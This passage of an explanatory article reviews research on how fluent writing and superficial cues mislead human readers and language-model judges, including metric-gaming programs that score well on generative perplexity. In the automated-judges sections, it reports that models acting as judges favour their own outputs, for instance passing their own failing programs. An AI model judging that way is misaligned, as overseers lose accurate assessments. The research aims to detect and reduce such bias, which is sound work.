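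The 36 visitors who knew Spanish well noticed every type of error, and misleading translations did not make them significantly less accurate. The 353 who knew some Spanish noticed clumsy English but not wrong meanings. The 63 who knew none didn't reliably notice even the clumsy English, although native English speakers had spotted it in an earlier check. The first and last groups were small, so the study could have missed moderate effects in them.

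Knowing the source language well therefore helped people separate fluency from correctness, but knowing a little wasn't enough. Visitors who didn't know Spanish often relied on a translation because they couldn't assess it, not because they were sure it was right.

### Long explanations and confident wording

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how the style of an explanation affects belief in the answer. Their 301 participants read answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o to exam and trivia questions, and estimated the probability that each was right. With the models' ordinary explanations, participants could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. Their estimates had an AUROC of about 0.59 to 0.60, where 0.5 is guessing, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' own probabilities.

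In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length and the stated confidence of the explanations. The long versions had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The briefest, at about nine words, contained only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". Participants trusted longer explanations more, but the extra length didn't help them tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Participants' AUROC was 0.54 with the long versions and 0.57 with the briefest. They were also much more confident in an answer when the explanation included "I am sure" instead of "I am not sure".

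A smaller study, *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (Friedman, Wang and colleagues, 2026), complicates the finding about length. In it, 24 professionals judged GPT-5's answers to critical-thinking questions. The researchers had ended some answers with a false conclusion after sound reasoning. Participants recognized these answers as wrong 25 percent of the time when they were short, 54 percent when they were of medium length and 31 percent when they were long. Guessing would give 50 percent, so the short and long answers seem to have misled people. But there were only seven wrong answers across the three lengths, and each question appeared at only one length, so the medium-length errors may have been easier to spot for reasons other than length.

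People can sometimes tell when a model is wrong. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), participants were significantly more confident in a model's responses when the responses were right. None of the three ways of displaying the model's uncertainty significantly changed their confidence. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people who trusted chatbots more did better when the chatbot was right but worse when it was wrong. Digital literacy helped people find the right answer even when the chatbot was misleading.

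### Why ease of reading can suggest truth

Psychologists call the ease with which people take in information *processing fluency*, and many think that people treat it as a sign of truth. In 1999, Reber and Schwarz printed statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read, and people judged the easy ones true more often. Repetition also makes a statement easier to process, and a 2010 meta-analysis by Dechêne and colleagues found that it raised judged truth by roughly half a standard deviation. An early experiment suggested that a hard-to-read font made people think more carefully and solve more trick questions, but Meyer and colleagues (2015) pooled it with 16 replication attempts and found no effect. The evidence is good for repetition but weaker for fluency in general, and none of these experiments varied how well the text was written.

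Treating good writing as a sign of correctness can still be reasonable if wrong answers are often badly written. Suppose an older system is right 80 percent of the time, and 90 percent of its right answers but only 30 percent of its wrong ones are well written. If an answer is well written, the odds that it is right triple (0.90/0.30 = 3), from 4:1 to 12:1, and the probability rises from 80 to 92 percent. A badly written answer has only a 36 percent chance of being right. Readers of the older translation system that produced "Schaue by dich around" could likewise see from the bad writing that a translation might be wrong.

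A newer system might also be right 80 percent of the time, but with 99 percent of its right answers and 97 percent of its wrong ones reading well. Reading well would then multiply the odds that an answer is right by only 0.99/0.97 = 1.02, which raises the probability from 80 to 80.3 percent. Broken sentences would still be a sign of error, because they would be three times as common among wrong answers as among right ones. But they would reveal only 3 percent of the errors, compared with 70 percent for the older system.

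Fluency stops being a useful sign of correctness here, even though the newer system makes no more mistakes than the older one. A reader who learned to trust well-written output from older software could keep trusting it without noticing the change. Martindale and Carpuat counted misleading translations, which read well but had the wrong meaning, in the entries to a 2016 translation competition. They found 434 among 43,911 segments, or about 1 percent.

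### Automated judges and predictable text

Developers often use a language model as a judge to score answers or pick the better of two. The judge can calculate how predictable an answer is to it, so it might favour some answers just because they are predictable.

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested whether language models favour their own responses when acting as judges. They used 33,000 chatbot conversations, each with two responses and a human verdict on which was better. GPT-4 clearly favoured its own responses. It agreed with people 94.5 percent of the time when they preferred its response, but only 42.5 percent of the time when they preferred the other model's.

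Wataoka and colleagues couldn't obtain perplexities from GPT-4, so they tested six open models. They grouped pairs of responses by the difference in perplexity and compared the judges' choices with people's. Four of the six favoured the lower-perplexity response more strongly than people did, and so did newer Llama models. For most judges, the pattern was much the same whether or not one of the responses was their own. Wataoka and colleagues concluded that a judge may favour its own text because that text is predictable to it.

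Later studies suggest that predictability is at most part of the explanation. In *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), the correlation between a judge's preference and the difference in log-perplexity was about −0.3 to −0.4, which corresponds to 9 to 16 percent of the variation in preference. Even at the same difference in perplexity, the judge was more likely to choose an English answer when the alternative was in Chinese than when it was also in English. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that judges scored the same text differently when told who had written it, which the text's perplexity can't explain.

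Self-preference persists even when the criteria are objective. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, asked 12 models whether programs would pass particular tests, then compared the verdicts with the known results. When a program failed a test, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to say it had passed if the program was its own rather than an unrelated model's. For the ratio to be that high, GPT-5 must have wrongly passed fewer than 5 percent of the unrelated models' failing programs. Its verdicts were 97 percent accurate overall.

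Some self-preference may come from repeated mistakes rather than favouritism. A model that misunderstands a problem when writing a program may misunderstand it in the same way when judging the program. A judge from another model family is less likely to share the mistake, which may be one reason panels of judges help. On an instruction-following test, Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote among judges from five families reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it, and was at least as accurate as the individual judges.

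### Formatting and other superficial cues

Formatting can influence judges far more than the order of the answers does. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) compared five judge models and measured a style bias of 0.10 to 0.76, mostly in favour of markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points, over plain prose. The bias towards answers in a particular position was at most 0.04. The most effective of nine remedies improved a Claude judge's performance by 11.5 percentage points, but the gains for GPT-4o and one other model were not statistically significant.

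Cues unrelated to quality can also make a judge reverse a correct verdict. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested this by adding such cues to pairs of answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo had originally chosen the better answer in 3,112 of 4,504 pairs. The cues changed 1,087 right verdicts to wrong and only 118 wrong ones to right, which reduced its accuracy from 69 to 48 percent, slightly below chance. A newer reward model was more robust, but the cues still changed 23 percent of its right verdicts. As a remedy, the researchers included examples of these cues in the judge's training.

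Two other remedies don't require retraining the judge. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) proposes having a judge criticise its first verdict for bias and then decide again. Its tests include wrong answers with invented citations, and comparisons between a wrong answer with neat equations and step headings and a plain but correct one. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) adjusts a judge's probabilities afterwards so that they are accurate for groups such as answers from its own model family. This reduced several biases and improved the judge's predictions of which answer people would prefer. But a judge that matches human preferences perfectly will also favour fluent mistakes when people do.

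### Nonsense with a good perplexity score

Generative perplexity, often used as a quality score for diffusion language models, rewards predictable text directly. The scoring model is usually GPT-2 Large. Franca and Tong wrote four simple programs to exploit this measure, including the repeating list of common words. None of the four has any trained parameters. Another program draws common words at random, a third does the same for half of the text and then copies that half, and the fourth strings together common five-token phrases. These are their scores on two collections of text, where lower is supposed to be better:

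| Source of the text | OpenWebText | One Billion Word |
|---|---|---|
| Real text | 17.1 | 56.9 |
| Best-scoring trained model | 19.3 | 72.1 |
| Repeating list of common words | 19.6 | 29.4 |
| Random words, with the first half copied | 40.8 | 62.0 |
| Common phrases strung together | 60.7 | 79.4 |
| Random common words | 99.9 | 75.0 |

On the One Billion Word collection, two of the programs beat every trained model. On OpenWebText, even random common words scored better than two of the trained diffusion models. In their conference abstract, Franca and Tong call these results state of the art. That is still true for One Billion Word, but in the latest version of the paper one trained model narrowly beats the word list on OpenWebText.

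They also proved that no generator can score better than one that always produces the scoring model's most probable text. Suppose the scoring model gives three texts probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. A generator that matches these probabilities has an average negative log-probability of 1.04. A generator that always produces the first text gets 0.69, which is a better score because lower is better, even though it can only write one text.

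In real models, too, generative perplexity can fall as outputs become less varied. CoBit-M, the diffusion model with the score of 19.3, came last among the trained models on measures of how closely its outputs, taken together, resembled real text. Giving it more computing steps lowered its generative perplexity but made its outputs more alike. *Generalized Interpolating Discrete Diffusion* (2025) similarly reports that as the cut-off for removing unlikely tokens rose, generative perplexity fell to "suspiciously low values" while the text became repetitive.

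That paper recommends using a more capable scoring model than GPT-2 Large, but this may not be enough. Macocco and colleagues measured perplexity with OLMo 2, which has 13 billion parameters, about 17 times as many as GPT-2 Large. Of five example texts, the one with the lowest perplexity, 4.29, just repeated "carrots are carrot". A sentence about London's population in the 2011 census scored 14.41, and the question "What is the sound of the carrot?" scored 50.31.

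Another option is to combine perplexity with a measure of variety. Macocco and colleagues found that the share of distinct words in a text had a rank correlation of 0.81 with fluency, whereas perplexity had none. *Generative Frontiers* (2026) recommends considering generative perplexity together with each text's word entropy. These measures detect simple loops but not Franca and Tong's word list, which has a higher word entropy than real text (5.93 versus 5.48) and no repeats in its first hundred tokens.

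Language-model judges were much harder to fool with this nonsense. Franca and Tong had four judges compare pairs of texts, and three ranked all four programs below every trained model. The fourth, MiniMax-M3, often called both texts poor and declared a tie. Nine people also compared 35-word openings from the trained models and from real text. Their ranking agreed fairly well with that of the largest judge, Nemotron (rank correlation 0.67).

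Judging quality from such short openings has limits, though. The nine people rated two of the diffusion models above real human writing, but with only 300 comparisons in total, this could be chance. A judge that sees one text at a time also can't tell whether a generator writes the same text every time. The comparisons tested how well the texts read, not whether the judges would notice a well-written falsehood.

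### Information from outside the text

Feedback on past answers can help people decide how far to trust a model. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer difficult two-option questions, then discuss five of them with a chatbot that argued for an assigned answer. Some people got a chatbot that had always argued for the right answer, and others got one that had always argued for the wrong answer.

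When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the reliable chatbot 67 percent of the time and the unreliable one 21 percent. Without this feedback, the reliable chatbot persuaded them 38 percent of the time and the unreliable one 48 percent. Jones and colleagues describe the two as equally persuasive. So participants did not work out from the conversations alone that the unreliable chatbot was always wrong. Arguing for the truth gave the chatbots an advantage only when participants were already confident in their own answers.

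The researchers chose questions that people answered correctly only about half the time, so participants had little knowledge to check the arguments against. People would presumably do better on topics they know well, as the museum visitors fluent in Spanish did.

The model's probabilities can also help readers if its wording reflects them. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this by selecting the ratings from their second experiment for which a hesitant, moderate or confident explanation happened to match the model's confidence. In these cases, participants were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and their confidence was closer to the model's accuracy. But their own answers to the exam questions did not become more accurate. Most of them lacked specialist knowledge, so recognising a doubtful answer did not help them find a better one.

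An automated judge can be very accurate when it has the correct answer to compare with. To score the trivia questions, Steyvers and colleagues gave GPT-4o the reference answers and asked whether each model answer meant the same thing. Its verdicts agreed with human scoring on 97 percent of 336 questions. The median answer was two words long, which made the comparison easy and left little room for style to influence the judge. For long answers, or questions with no reference answer, a judge would have to rely much more on the text itself.
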